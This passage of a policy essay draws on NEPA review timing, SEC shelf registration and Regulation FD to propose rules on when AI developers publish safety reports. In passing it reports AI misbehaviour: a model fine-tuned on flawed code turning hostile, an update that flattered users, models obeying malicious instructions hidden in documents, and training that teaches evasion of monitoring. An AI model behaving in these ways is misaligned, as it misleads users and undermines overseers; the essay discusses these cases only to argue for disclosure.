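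This reasoning applies well to AI companies, which make long-range forecasts for investors. A company that cites expected future models in its prospectus, as Anthropic did, can hardly claim that the risks of those models are too speculative to discuss. But the overall pace of progress is easier to predict than whether a particular model will be able to help design a pathogen.

The court also recommended that agencies check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a study was due, and give written reasons if they decided to wait. An AI developer could do the same at set points during training with little extra work. Its reasons for waiting would then be on record before anyone knew how the model had turned out.

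The Supreme Court was less willing to let judges decide when an environmental impact statement is due. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single study of coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Interior Department had a national coal program and was considering individual mines, but had no plan for the region. The Court held that a statement is due only when an agency makes a recommendation or report on an actual proposal, and that judges may not weigh factors of their own to require one earlier. If several related proposals are pending at once, the agency must consider their combined effects.

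The breeder program would probably still have needed a study, since the Commission asked Congress to fund it every year. But *Kleppe* gives an agency a reason to keep its plans vague. Congress has since defined a proposal as the stage when an agency has a goal, is actively preparing to choose how to achieve it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects. For an AI model, that stage would usually come late in training or soon afterward, when the developer is planning a launch and has something worth testing.

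### Giving up the right to refuse

An agency can commit itself long before any physical work begins. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the government had sold oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana without an EIS. It planned to study the effects later, when a company asked to drill. Some leases barred the company from using the surface without further approval, so the government could still forbid drilling. Under the others, it could impose conditions on drilling but could not forbid it. The appeals court required an EIS before the government sold any lease under which it could not forbid drilling.

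In March 1996, federal officials signed an agreement to support the Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, in seeking an international quota to hunt gray whales. They did not publish a draft environmental assessment until August 1997, and the final version found no significant effect. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the assessment had come too late, because officials who had already promised their support and spent more than a year working for the quota were likely to slant the assessment in favor of the quota.

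An AI developer is in a similar position if it promises a cloud provider a new model by June, with penalties for delay, and finishes its safety tests in May. The tests may be honest and competent, but the people who interpret them know that a bad result could lead to penalties. The contract could reduce this pressure by letting the developer postpone or cancel delivery without penalty if it finds an unacceptable risk. This would preserve the right to refuse, as the more restrictive Montana leases did.

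Such a clause cannot remove every pressure to release. Executives may have told investors about the launch, or a rival may be about to release a competing model. *Metcalf* would be hard to apply to these pressures, because every large project builds up momentum before anyone has finished studying it, and that momentum is harder for a court to date than a signed contract.

### What waiting is worth

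Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the economic argument for reviewing an irreversible step before taking it. They considered whether to develop a wilderness whose value was uncertain. If people will learn more about that value later, leaving the land alone has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it later but cannot undo the development. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

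A two-period example shows how this works for an AI model. Suppose the model brings society a benefit of 10 in each period of use. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, which a review will reveal at the end of the first period. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can recall them, and the flaw causes harm of 200. If the developer hosts the model instead, it can withdraw access when the review ends, which limits the harm to 50.

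| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 0 |
| Wait for the review, then release if there is no flaw | 0 + 90% of 10 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Host the model now and withdraw it if there is a flaw | 10 + 90% of 10 = 19 | 10% of 50 = 5 | 14 |

Without a review, releasing the weights now or never releasing them would at best break even. The review raises the value of waiting to 9, a gain economists call quasi-option value. The review adds nothing if the weights are already public when it ends.

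The third choice beats waiting because users benefit during the first period and the developer can still correct its mistake. The developer could also host the model for one period and then release the weights if the review found no flaw. If hosting were as useful as open weights, that plan would also yield 14. The example therefore supports a required wait much more strongly for open weights than for hosted models.

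The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. With the same benefits and harms, releasing the weights at once would be better than waiting if the chance of a flaw were below about 5%, and hosting the model would be better than waiting if the chance were below 20%. The quality of the review matters at least as much. If the review missed half of all serious flaws, a model that passed would still have about a 5% chance of having one, and the expected harm of releasing the weights would slightly exceed the remaining benefit of 10. Waiting would then be worth nothing. A law that required a delay without ensuring that anyone tested the model during it could easily do more harm than good.

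The calculation also includes harm to everyone. A developer that gets most of the benefit and bears little of the harm would prefer to release the weights immediately, even when society would do better by waiting. It may have little reason to wait unless a law requires it.

### Splitting a project into small pieces

An agency can also weaken a review by segmentation, dividing one project into parts that each look harmless. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service planned a road into an Idaho forest so that companies could cut timber there, but it assessed the road alone and left the timber sales for later. The appeals court required a single review because the sales depended on the road and were its only purpose. Officials would also be more inclined to approve the sales once the government had paid for the road.

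Courts often ask whether each part of a project has independent utility, meaning that it would be worth doing even if the other parts never followed. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had separately reviewed four upgrades to one gas pipeline in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The upgrades followed one another within a few years and together formed a continuous new line. The D.C. Circuit held that FERC should have considered them together, because it had not shown that each had independent utility and its reviews had overlapped.

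A developer could split an AI release in a similar way, giving a model to 20 customers in a preview, then to 500, and then to everyone, and calling the early stages evaluation to postpone its report. Whether a stage has independent utility is a better test than how many customers it reaches. A security firm's two-week examination is useful even if the developer never releases the model. But a preview that mainly helps customers build products for launch day has little use without the launch, so the developer should have to report before the preview starts.

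A rule against segmentation should not discourage staged access, which can make a release safer because a developer may discover a flaw while only 20 customers have the model. The developer could assess the whole planned release before the preview, then report what it learned before each expansion. Agencies do something similar when they study a broad program once and "tier" shorter project reviews to it. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) reports that the median tiered environmental impact statement for low-carbon energy took 593 days, compared with 1,087 for a standard one. Those figures come from small samples and exclude the time agencies spent on the original program study.

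Each new model builds on the last, but a developer could not sensibly review ten years of future models as one project. Because overlap in time mattered in *Delaware Riverkeeper*, a reasonable limit on the test might be to assess together only the stages that the developer has already planned and expects to carry out within months.

### Deadlines and fewer public steps

Complaints about delay led Congress to amend NEPA in June 2023. An agency now has two years to complete an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment, although it can extend either deadline after consulting the applicant. If the agency misses the deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away. An EIS can be at most 150 pages long, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices. Since July 2025, a sponsor that pays 125% of the expected cost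 can get an EIS within a year.

Reviews were already getting faster before these deadlines. The median time from notice of intent to final EIS fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.8 in 2022 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Only 41% of the statements that agencies finished in 2024 met the two-year standard, but many had begun before it applied. The page limits have had a modest effect so far. Zapatka and Landau found that the median energy EIS shrank from 260 pages to 212 after the 2023 law, but 35% exceeded 300. They did not measure appendices, and agencies may have moved some material there.

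Official durations can also understate how long a review takes. Soraghan (2026), in *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, quotes Alex Herrgott, a former federal permitting official, on a "starting block loophole". Agencies used to ask companies for months of studies before declaring an application complete, and the official clock started only afterward. A deadline for reviewing AI models would need a starting point that the regulator could not postpone this way, such as the day it receives a specified set of test results.

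The steps that gave the public time to respond have lost much of their legal basis. The draft environmental impact statement (EIS), the 45-day comment period and the 30-day wait all came from regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). In 2024, the D.C. Circuit concluded that CEQ had no authority to issue binding regulations. President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind the regulations in January 2025, and CEQ withdrew them the next month. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. The Act itself requires an agency to invite comments only when it announces that it will prepare an EIS.

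Agencies are now writing their own procedures. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts more than 60 agencies that have revised their rules or are doing so, and 195 newly adopted categorical exclusions. Soraghan reports that officials often no longer ask the public for comments. Environmental groups have sued over nine mining, oil and gas projects that the Interior Department reviewed without public comment, some of them under emergency procedures. Ted Boling, who worked on permitting at Interior and CEQ for decades, warns that skipping comments may backfire, because they alert an agency to problems that opponents could otherwise raise for the first time in court.

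Such lawsuits have become harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway board had prepared a 3,600-page EIS, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, but a lower court wanted more analysis of the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that courts must give agencies substantial deference, and that the board did not have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. Lower courts have since generally followed the ruling closely, according to the National Law Review.

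The ruling probably does not legalize segmentation, because the drilling and refining were other companies' projects rather than parts of the railway. But judges will now defer more to an agency's view of where one project ends and the next begins. The withdrawn regulations also contained the definition of "connected actions" that the court relied on in *Thomas*.

The main lesson for AI is that a legislature should write the steps it cares about into the statute. If only an agency's regulations provide time to read the study, that time can disappear when the administration changes. A typical EIS takes 2.2 years, which is far too long for AI because many models would be obsolete by then. But NEPA's central rule, that an agency must complete the study before it commits itself, does not require a long study.

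### Why NEPA does not reach AI companies

The National Environmental Policy Act binds only federal agencies. It covers a private project only when the project involves a federal decision, such as a permit or a grant, and it now excludes projects that have minimal federal funding or whose outcome the agency cannot control. A company that trains a model with its own money and releases it without a federal permit does not need an environmental impact statement. A data center on federal land might require one, but the statement would mainly cover the center's effects on land, air and water.

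The Act would probably not cover most AI risks, even if a federal agency made a decision about a model. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Fear of a nuclear accident did not qualify, and a cyberattack or a fraud scheme probably would not either.

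Some states go further than NEPA. California's environmental review law covers private projects, such as housing developments, if they need approval from a state or local agency. The review is therefore tied to a public decision. AI developers do not need approval to release a model, so the only decision is the company's, and outsiders may never learn when it was made. Even under SB 53, the timing of the pre-deployment review depends on when the developer considers itself to have decided.

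A new law could instead require the developer to finish its risk assessment before its first commitment that leaves a record, whether that is announcing a launch date, signing a contract that fixes one, or uploading the weights for public download. Confidential contracts would be hard to police, but a regulator could ask for them after an incident. Some developers would no doubt put off the assessment by leaving their launch dates open for as long as possible. The rule would still serve its purpose, because a developer that has not promised a date is freer to delay when a test goes badly.

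## 1982 to 2005: one registration for many offerings, and frequent model updates

A large company may sell bonds dozens of times a year, and until 1982 each sale generally needed its own registration statement. The company had to describe its business, accounts and risks again, although most of this was already in its periodic reports, and then wait for the SEC to declare the statement effective. Interest rates could rise while it waited. A similar problem arises when AI developers update a model every few weeks. A full safety report for each update would mostly repeat the last one, but without any report, users might not learn of an important change.

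Shelf registration lets a company register securities once and sell them in batches when it chooses. The SEC introduced it as an experiment, Rule 415, in March 1982 and made it permanent in November 1983.

### How a shelf sale works

Shelf registration relies on the reports that public companies already file. In 1966, the lawyer Milton Cohen pointed out that the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made companies disclose much the same facts under two separate systems. Form S-3, the short registration form, connects the two through incorporation by reference. The company lists its annual, quarterly and event reports instead of repeating them, and they legally become part of the registration statement. Reports the company files later also become part of it, so each one updates the registration statement automatically, as Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg explain in *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered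 Offering Reform*.

A typical shelf sale has four steps:

1. The company files Form S-3 with a base prospectus, which describes the kinds of securities it may sell but leaves out the price and date.
2. The SEC declares the registration statement effective.
3. When the company wants to sell, it agrees on terms with underwriters, the banks that buy the securities and resell them to investors.
4. It sells the securities, often the same day, and files a short prospectus supplement with the terms, generally within two business days.

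The SEC does not have to review each sale made under a shelf registration. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) describes this as the main source of a shelf's speed and certainty.

At first, a company could include in a shelf registration only the securities it expected to sell within two years. Since 2005, it has had to file a new registration statement every three years. If it files on time, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) lets it keep selling under the old statement for up to 180 days after the third anniversary, while it waits for the new one to take effect.

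### The reform of 2005

By 2005, some companies were selling securities so often that even one SEC review every few years could interfere with their offerings. The SEC counted 12,551 registered offerings by 2,875 listed companies between 1997 and 2004. One company sold debt 209 times in one year.

The SEC therefore created well-known seasoned issuers, the large companies that the same reform allowed to make offers at any time. To qualify, a company must have at least $700 million in public shares or $1 billion in recent registered debt, and it must have filed its reports on time for at least a year (SEC 2005). Its shelf registration takes effect on filing, so the company can sell securities that day without SEC review.

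The SEC used size as a proxy for outside scrutiny, and gave up advance review of the largest sellers because it expected analysts and investors to catch most problems. Companies above the $700 million line that sold securities in those years had an average of 12 analysts following them, and institutions owned about half their shares. Well-known seasoned issuers were about 30% of listed companies in 2004, but they accounted for about 95% of the stock market's value.

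The reform also made each prospectus supplement part of the registration statement. Each sale now sets a new date for judging whether that statement was accurate, at least in lawsuits against the company and its underwriters. They cannot defend a misleading sale in the third year by showing that the base prospectus was accurate in the first year.

Rule 159 dealt with a smaller gap, which arises when an investor commits to buying bonds before the company has filed the supplement. Suppose the seller describes the company's sales as stable, the investor commits by telephone that morning, and the supplement filed that evening reveals that the company's largest customer has left. The rule requires a court deciding whether the seller misled the investor to ignore anything the investor learned only after committing to buy. The seller can repair the mistake by disclosing the news and giving the investor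 a real chance to cancel.

Sellers are liable under these provisions only for false statements and for omissions that make their statements misleading, so the rule does not require them to disclose everything before a sale. Some feared the rule would slow offerings, but the SEC replied that companies now had enough ways to inform investors quickly, and called its interpretation "unassailable".

### Size or a record of timely reports

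The SEC's May 2026 proposal to loosen the limits on offers would also open shelf registration to many more companies. A company now generally needs a year of reporting and $75 million of shares in public hands to use Form S-3 without limits on how much it sells. The proposal would drop both requirements. Orrick's *Registered Offering Reform* (2026) cites an SEC estimate that the number of companies able to sell unlimited amounts this way would rise by more than 60%. Any exchange-listed company could have its shelf registrations take effect automatically after a year of reporting, if it had filed on time and had no disqualifying history.

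Anthropic went public in November 2026, so under the current rules it cannot use a shelf registration until about December 2027. Under the proposal, it could have filed one right after its offering, unless it had agreed with its underwriters to wait.

The SEC's case rests mainly on technology. When it introduced a short form in 1967, investors had to visit a reading room or pay for copies to see a company's reports. Now they can read them online immediately. In *Statement On Proposing Registered Offering Reform*, SEC Commissioner Uyeda (2026) noted that the iPhone did not exist when the agency last overhauled the shelf rules. Easy access does not make a report reliable, however, and Juarez and colleagues suggest that the first-year wait still protects investors because newly public companies are learning to produce accurate quarterly reports.

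Three industry associations think the new eligibility rules would make it harder for some banks to raise money, according to *Banks fear SEC rule may limit access to capital markets* (Volkova, 2026). The comment period closed on 27 July (White & Case, 2026), and the plan was still a proposal in the autumn.

The SEC would still require companies to file on time. A company that files a single report late, even an event report on Form 8-K, can currently lose the use of Form S-3 for a year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026) explains that the proposal would forgive one late report in 12 months if the company filed it within seven days of the deadline.

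### Cheaper sales and hurried checks

Early research suggested that shelf registration saved companies money. David Kidwell, Wayne Marr and Rodney Thompson (1984), among others, found that companies paid interest rates roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower on bonds they sold from a shelf. A plausible reason is that a company with a shelf could ask several banks for bids on the same morning and take the best.

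However, companies chose whether to use a shelf, and those that did may have been able to borrow cheaply anyway. Allen, Lamy and Thompson (1990) corrected for this and found the apparent saving largely disappeared. Shelf registration became a standard way to sell bonds, so companies clearly valued the speed, but the evidence that it lowered interest rates is weak.

Underwriters objected from the start that they would not have time to check the company. An underwriter is liable for false statements in a registration statement unless it made a reasonable investigation, known as due diligence. Under the old system, underwriters had weeks to investigate between filing and sale, but in a shelf sale they might have a day. Companies and banks adapted by holding regular due diligence meetings throughout the year, so they had done most of the work before anyone proposed a sale.

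The collapse of the telephone company WorldCom showed that the concern was reasonable. In May 2001, WorldCom sold almost $12 billion of bonds using a registration statement that incorporated false accounts by reference. Incorporation by reference saves repetition, but it also carries any mistake in the original report into every later sale. WorldCom went bankrupt the next year. The underwriters argued that they were entitled to rely on the audited accounts, but in 2004 Judge Denise Cote ruled that they could not do so if warning signs should have made them look further. She left it to a jury to decide whether there had been such signs, and the underwriters settled for about $6 billion.

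The best-known study of the 2005 reform looked at its looser limits on speech. Nemit Shroff, Amy Sun, Hal White and Weining Zhang (2013) found that after the reform, companies disclosed significantly more before share offerings, and they linked the additional disclosure to smaller information gaps among investors and a lower cost of raising money. This is decent evidence that letting companies speak earlier can help buyers, but it doesn't show that dropping the SEC's review was harmless, because the study did not test that change separately.

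### A base report and supplements for AI

In the AI equivalent, a developer would first publish a base safety report for a family of models, with its full test results, its safeguards, and the tools and uses the tests covered. A regulator could require a short wait, perhaps 20 days, before the first model in the family went on sale.

Before each later update went live, the developer would publish a supplement of a few pages, with no further waiting period. The supplement would list what had changed, the results of a fixed set of safety tests, and any safeguard that the developer had weakened or removed. Like underwriters, outside evaluators would have only a day to check an update, so they would need standing access to new versions during development.

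The developer would need a new base report, and a new wait, if any of the following happened:

- a result on a dangerous-capability test rose by more than a set margin above the base report;
- the model crossed a risk threshold in the developer's safety framework;
- the developer planned to release the weights, or to give the model powers that the base report did not cover;
- the base report reached a fixed age, perhaps six months.

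A developer should compare each update with the base report. If it compared each update only with the previous one, it could raise a dangerous capability a little at a time without ever exceeding the margin.

A developer that published a supplement late would lose this privilege for a year, during which every update would require a full report and a waiting period. Forgiving one short delay, as the SEC proposes, seems sensible, since a regulator may hesitate to impose such a large penalty for a clerical error. The penalty deters late publication only if the ordinary procedure is slow. SB 53 requires no wait, so a developer in California that lost access to a shorter form would mostly just have more to write.

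A record of punctual reports and regular access for outside evaluators would be a better test of which developers qualify than size. Analysts follow a large company because its shares are worth studying, but a developer's revenue does not show whether outsiders have tested its models properly. A new developer could qualify by completing the full procedure for its first model.

Rule 159 is harder to adapt, because an update to a hosted model often reaches customers who make no new decision to buy. A hospital that chose a model in January may be using a different one in March. Publishing the supplement before the update would help only if the hospital could refuse the update. Some developers already let business customers keep using an earlier version for a time, and a rule could require developers to offer this when an update needs a supplement.

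### Three updates to one model

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer publishes a base report in January for a model that scores 20% on a test of how well it helps with dangerous laboratory work. The developer's framework treats a score of 50% as high risk, and the rule requires a new base report for any rise of more than 10 percentage points.

| Update | Purpose | Score | Rise since January | Disclosure |
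|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Better Spanish | 21% | 1 point | Supplement, no wait |
| May | Longer documents | 26% | 6 points | Supplement, no wait |
| July | Help for chemists | 44% | 24 points | New base report and 20-day wait |

The first two updates go out as quickly as they would today. The July update adds a dangerous capability but stays below the developer's own threshold, so a rule based on that threshold alone would not cover it. The margin triggers a wait that gives officials and researchers time to examine the new results. Customers can keep using the May version in the meantime, so the delay is less disruptive than it would be for an entirely new model.

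The procedure works here only because the developer ran the laboratory test on an update meant for chemists. If the same jump had come from the March update, a developer free to choose its own tests might have checked only the model's Spanish. Its supplement would then have been accurate but would not have disclosed the jump. Every update should therefore go through the same core tests, whatever its purpose.

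### When a small update changes behavior sharply

The comparison with securities is weakest here. A company chooses the terms of a bond sale and knows what they are, and a small sale rarely transforms a large company. But an AI developer has to test a model to learn how an update changed it, and the amount of retraining doesn't reliably predict the result.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it wished for. A supplement based on the developer's intentions would have mentioned only a change in how the model wrote code.

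OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI's release process had no test for this fault, and its standard tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

A short supplement would probably not have prevented that release, since it would have reported the good results, but it could have helped outsiders find the cause faster. Developers cannot recall weights once they release them, so the procedure should require a new base report for every such release, even when the update looks trivial.

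### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

SB 53 leaves this decision largely to developers, because large developers set their own threshold for a new transparency report in their safety frameworks. Under the text that AGORA archived, smaller frontier developers must also publish a report for substantial modifications, but they do not need a framework, so they do not have to publish a threshold.

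This flexibility is defensible because developers know their models better than legislators do, and a number written into the statute could soon be out of date. The law also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a published test binds them to some extent. If a developer promised a new report whenever a dangerous-capability score rose by 10 points, California could act against it for failing to publish one after a rise of 24.

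But the developer can choose a test that its updates will rarely meet. In the example above, if the framework set the threshold for a substantial modification at 50%, none of the three updates would require a report. A vague test is even safer for the developer, because nobody can easily prove that it applied. Developers have already released some variants of their models without a separate system card.

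Companies that sell securities also decide first whether news is important enough to disclose, but a court can later disagree under a standard the company did not write. California could move closer to this arrangement by setting a minimum test and letting developers adopt stricter ones. The minimum should depend on measured changes in capability and safeguards, because a test based on computing power would have missed Betley's model, which needed very little retraining.

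## 2000: telling every audience at the same time

A company can meet every deadline for public disclosure and still tell some people first. In the 1990s, many US companies privately told favored stock analysts and large investors that earnings would be better or worse than expected. Those investors could trade on the information, while everyone else saw the share price move and only later learned why.

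Insider-trading law did not clearly forbid companies from giving analysts important information before the public, partly because the Supreme Court had sided with an analyst who passed on inside information in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). The SEC proposed a rule against the practice in December 1999 and received nearly 6,000 comment letters, most from individual investors who supported it. The rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), took effect on 23 October 2000.

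The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) compares these briefings to insider trading, because in both cases people profit from access rather than skill or hard work. It also warns that managers could use information as a reward. Analysts had a reason to write kinder reports, because those who published negative ones might not be invited to the next call. This second concern applies fairly well to AI, since many evaluators, journalists and business customers depend on developers for early access.

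### What the rule requires

Regulation FD requires a company to make material information public only if it shares that information with certain outsiders, so a company can comply by telling nobody.

The rule applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, except foreign ones. Within those companies, it applies to senior officials and to employees who regularly talk to investors or market professionals. It covers what these people disclose to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers, and shareholders who are likely to trade on the news. The SEC first proposed covering disclosure to anyone outside the company, but narrowed the rule so that companies could still talk freely to customers, suppliers, journalists and regulators.

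The deadline depends on what the speaker knew. If the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and nonpublic, the disclosure is intentional and the company must inform the public at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must inform the public promptly. *Definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the outer limit at 24 hours or the start of the next trading day on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. This period starts once a senior official has found out about the disclosure and either realizes that the news was material and nonpublic or is reckless in failing to realize it. If that happens on a Friday evening, the company has until trading opens on Monday. It can file a Form 8-K or use another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release.

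The eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, bankers and accountants, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. It also exempts most communications in a registered share offering, since the quiet-period rules already govern them. The original rule also exempted disclosures to credit-rating agencies that published their ratings, but that exception was gone by the end of 2010.

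The confidentiality exception has no time limit. This matters less in securities because listed companies have to publish their results every quarter anyway. AI developers have no such schedule for publishing most safety findings.

### AT&T and Siebel

The largest penalty under Regulation FD so far came from a case much like those the SEC wrote the rule to prevent. In March 2016, AT&T learned that weak smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts. According to the SEC (2022), three of its executives telephoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures. The analysts cut their forecasts, and AT&T beat the lowered average forecast when it published its results in April. In December 2022, more than six years after the calls, the company agreed to pay $6.25 million and the executives $25,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the allegations.

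The SEC lost its best-known case under the 2000 rule, against the software company Siebel Systems. Siebel had paid $250,000 in 2002 to settle an earlier charge. On 30 April 2003, its chief financial officer, Kenneth Goldman, attended a private meeting with an investment firm and an invitation-only dinner hosted by Morgan Stanley. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, he described business as "good" or "better" and mentioned possible sales worth $5 million each. Weeks earlier, the company's chairman had publicly described an "apocalyptic economic environment". The SEC argued that the private remarks were materially more positive than the public ones.

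Judge George Daniels dismissed the SEC's complaint in *S.E.C. v. Siebel Systems, Inc.* (2005). In a passage that the law firm WilmerHale quotes, he criticized the SEC for scrutinizing every word, "including the tense of verbs". Officials may put public information in their own words, and a court should compare the substance.

The ruling makes sense, since officials would stop talking if the rule punished every change of phrasing. But the ruling may have encouraged evasion. Ashiq Ali and his co-authors found that selective disclosure increased after the SEC's defeat. The increase probably included both lawful hints and material information that the rule forbids companies to share selectively.

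### What happened to analysts and small companies

*The effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) measured how far share prices moved when analysts issued forecasts and recommendations, in a two-year window around the date the rule took effect. The movements were 28% smaller afterward, apparently because analysts had less private news to pass on. The stock-market slump of those years is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the drop varied with features of the brokerage and the stock that were related to earlier selective disclosure.

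*SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2004) found that whether the public got the news instead depended on a company's size. Large companies became about twice as likely to announce earnings news early, and the number of analysts following them rose by 7%. Small companies, those below the median market value, did not significantly increase their early announcements and lost 17% of their analysts.

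They also estimated that the annual return investors demanded on small companies' shares rose by about 1.38 percentage points. The estimate comes from a standard model of share returns, in which one factor is the gap between the returns of small and large companies. After the rule, small companies' sensitivity to this factor rose by 0.71. The factor's average return was 0.16% a month, so the increase added about 0.11 percentage points a month to the return investors demanded. Gomes and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the 2007 journal version.

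CFO pointed out that brokerages were laying off analysts at the time because markets were falling, and that a settlement over biased research led to further cuts. Gomes and colleagues partly address this by finding that small companies no analyst had followed before the rule saw no significant rise in their cost of capital, although they went through the same slump. But only companies with analysts could lose them to layoffs, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the layoffs. The rule plausibly hurt some small companies, but the figure of 1.38 points is rough.

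Gomes and colleagues' finding on complexity is perhaps the most relevant to AI. Small companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and software, lost 21% of their analysts, compared with 11% for other small companies. They argue that complex information is easier to explain in a long private conversation than in a public announcement. The same is probably true of AI safety test results, which can depend on prompts, tools and scoring choices that a published summary leaves out.

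Later evidence suggests that some private disclosure continued. *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?* (Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, 2016) examined trading around the 8-Ks that companies filed to comply with the rule. Twenty percent of the abnormal trading in the two hours around each disclosure took place in the hour before it. Company insiders and large traders accounted for about half of that early trading. Some of it may reflect insiders trading for themselves rather than tips to outsiders, but either way the news did not reach everyone at once. The SEC brought only ten enforcement actions in the rule's first seven years.

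### Who got Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic let selected organizations use it to repair their systems first. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners in this program, Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

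By 2 June, the initial partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was extending access to about 150 more organizations.

The safety information followed a different order. The system card was public on the day of the announcement, when Willison (2026) linked to it in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

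| Audience | The model | The system card | Details of a particular flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners | By 7 April | 7 April | When they find it in their own software |
| About 150 more organizations | After 2 June | 7 April | When they find it in their own software |
| Everyone else | Not during the preview | 7 April | When someone publishes it |

The system card did well by the standard of Regulation FD, because the public could read it as soon as the partners could. For people outside the program, disclosure came before the product, much as it does in the waiting period for new shares. California's SB 53 probably required the report by the time the partners got access anyway, since partners who scan their own software are using the model for real work rather than just evaluating it.

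OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages for another reason. It initially limited the release in June 2026 because the US government asked it to, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The government evidently knew enough about the model to make the request before most customers could use it, and a selected group then got access first.

Under SB 53, OpenAI had to publish its report when that group got access, unless the group was mainly testing the model. An equal-timing rule would require OpenAI to publish any safety results when it gave them to the group, even if the group was mainly testing the model.

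### The case for equal timing

None of the three state laws requires a developer that shares information with one party to share it with everyone at the same time. Suppose a bank asks about a model during a preview, and the developer says that in 8% of tests the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents. The bank can then keep the model away from outside email. A hospital in the same preview that did not think to ask may connect the model to its inbox. The developer could easily tell the bank, the hospital and the public on the same day.

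Rival developers may also need the information. If one company discovers that a common training method teaches models to evade monitoring, others may be using the same method. A private warning to two friendly companies would leave the rest exposed.

Investors already have some protection. Regulation FD has applied to Anthropic since its November 2026 share offering made it a listed company, so it cannot privately tell a fund manager about an unreleased model's abilities if the news is material to its shares. It can still tell a customer who owns no shares. The rule does not apply to OpenAI, which is a private company.

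Releasing information to everyone at the same time would not, however, give everyone equal access to a model. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named Glasswing partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have competitors that might have wanted the same early access. A small software company could learn from the system card that Mythos Preview was dangerous, but could not use the model to find flaws in its own product. Fair access depends on how a developer chooses its partners. Anthropic has since moved toward a more open process, with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

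### Exceptions an AI rule would need

A strict equal-timing rule would make AI less safe. Outside evaluators have to see a model and its early test results before anyone can publish their findings. Software makers need time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. Some findings, such as the exact prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon, should probably never be public. If the law made developers choose between telling everyone and telling nobody, many would tell nobody, as critics of Regulation FD feared companies would.

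An AI rule could require a developer to inform customers, investors and other developers at the same time, with exceptions for people who need the information to reduce the danger.

Evaluators should get private information on condition that they may publish their conclusions once the model is released. Regulation FD's general exception for confidentiality agreements would be too broad, since a developer could require an evaluator to stay silent forever, or stop inviting one that was too critical. The old exception for credit-rating agencies is a better model, because it let companies share private information with them only if the agencies made their ratings public.

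The exception for defenders should cover those who can repair a particular flaw, and it should expire. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. When a program finds 10,000 serious flaws in two months, repairs may take longer, especially where volunteers maintain the software, so a regulator should be able to extend the deadline for unrepaired flaws.

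Government agencies would also need an exception, as Regulation FD in effect gives them. But officials who influence which companies get a model first, as they may have done with GPT-5.6, can also show favoritism. The developer should at least have to publish the criteria for early access and the names of the organizations that received it, unless naming them would create a security risk.

For lasting hazards, the developer could tell the public what kind of harm the model makes easier and how serious the problem is, but give the method only to a regulator and qualified evaluators.

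The *Siebel* case suggests that a duty to share all "material safety information" would lead to disputes over wording. The SEC refused to list what counts as material because corporate news is too varied. Safety results are more uniform, so a legislature could name the main ones, such as scores on dangerous-capability tests and known failures of safeguards. Developers could then discuss a published result at length with an evaluator or customer without having to share the conversation with everyone else.

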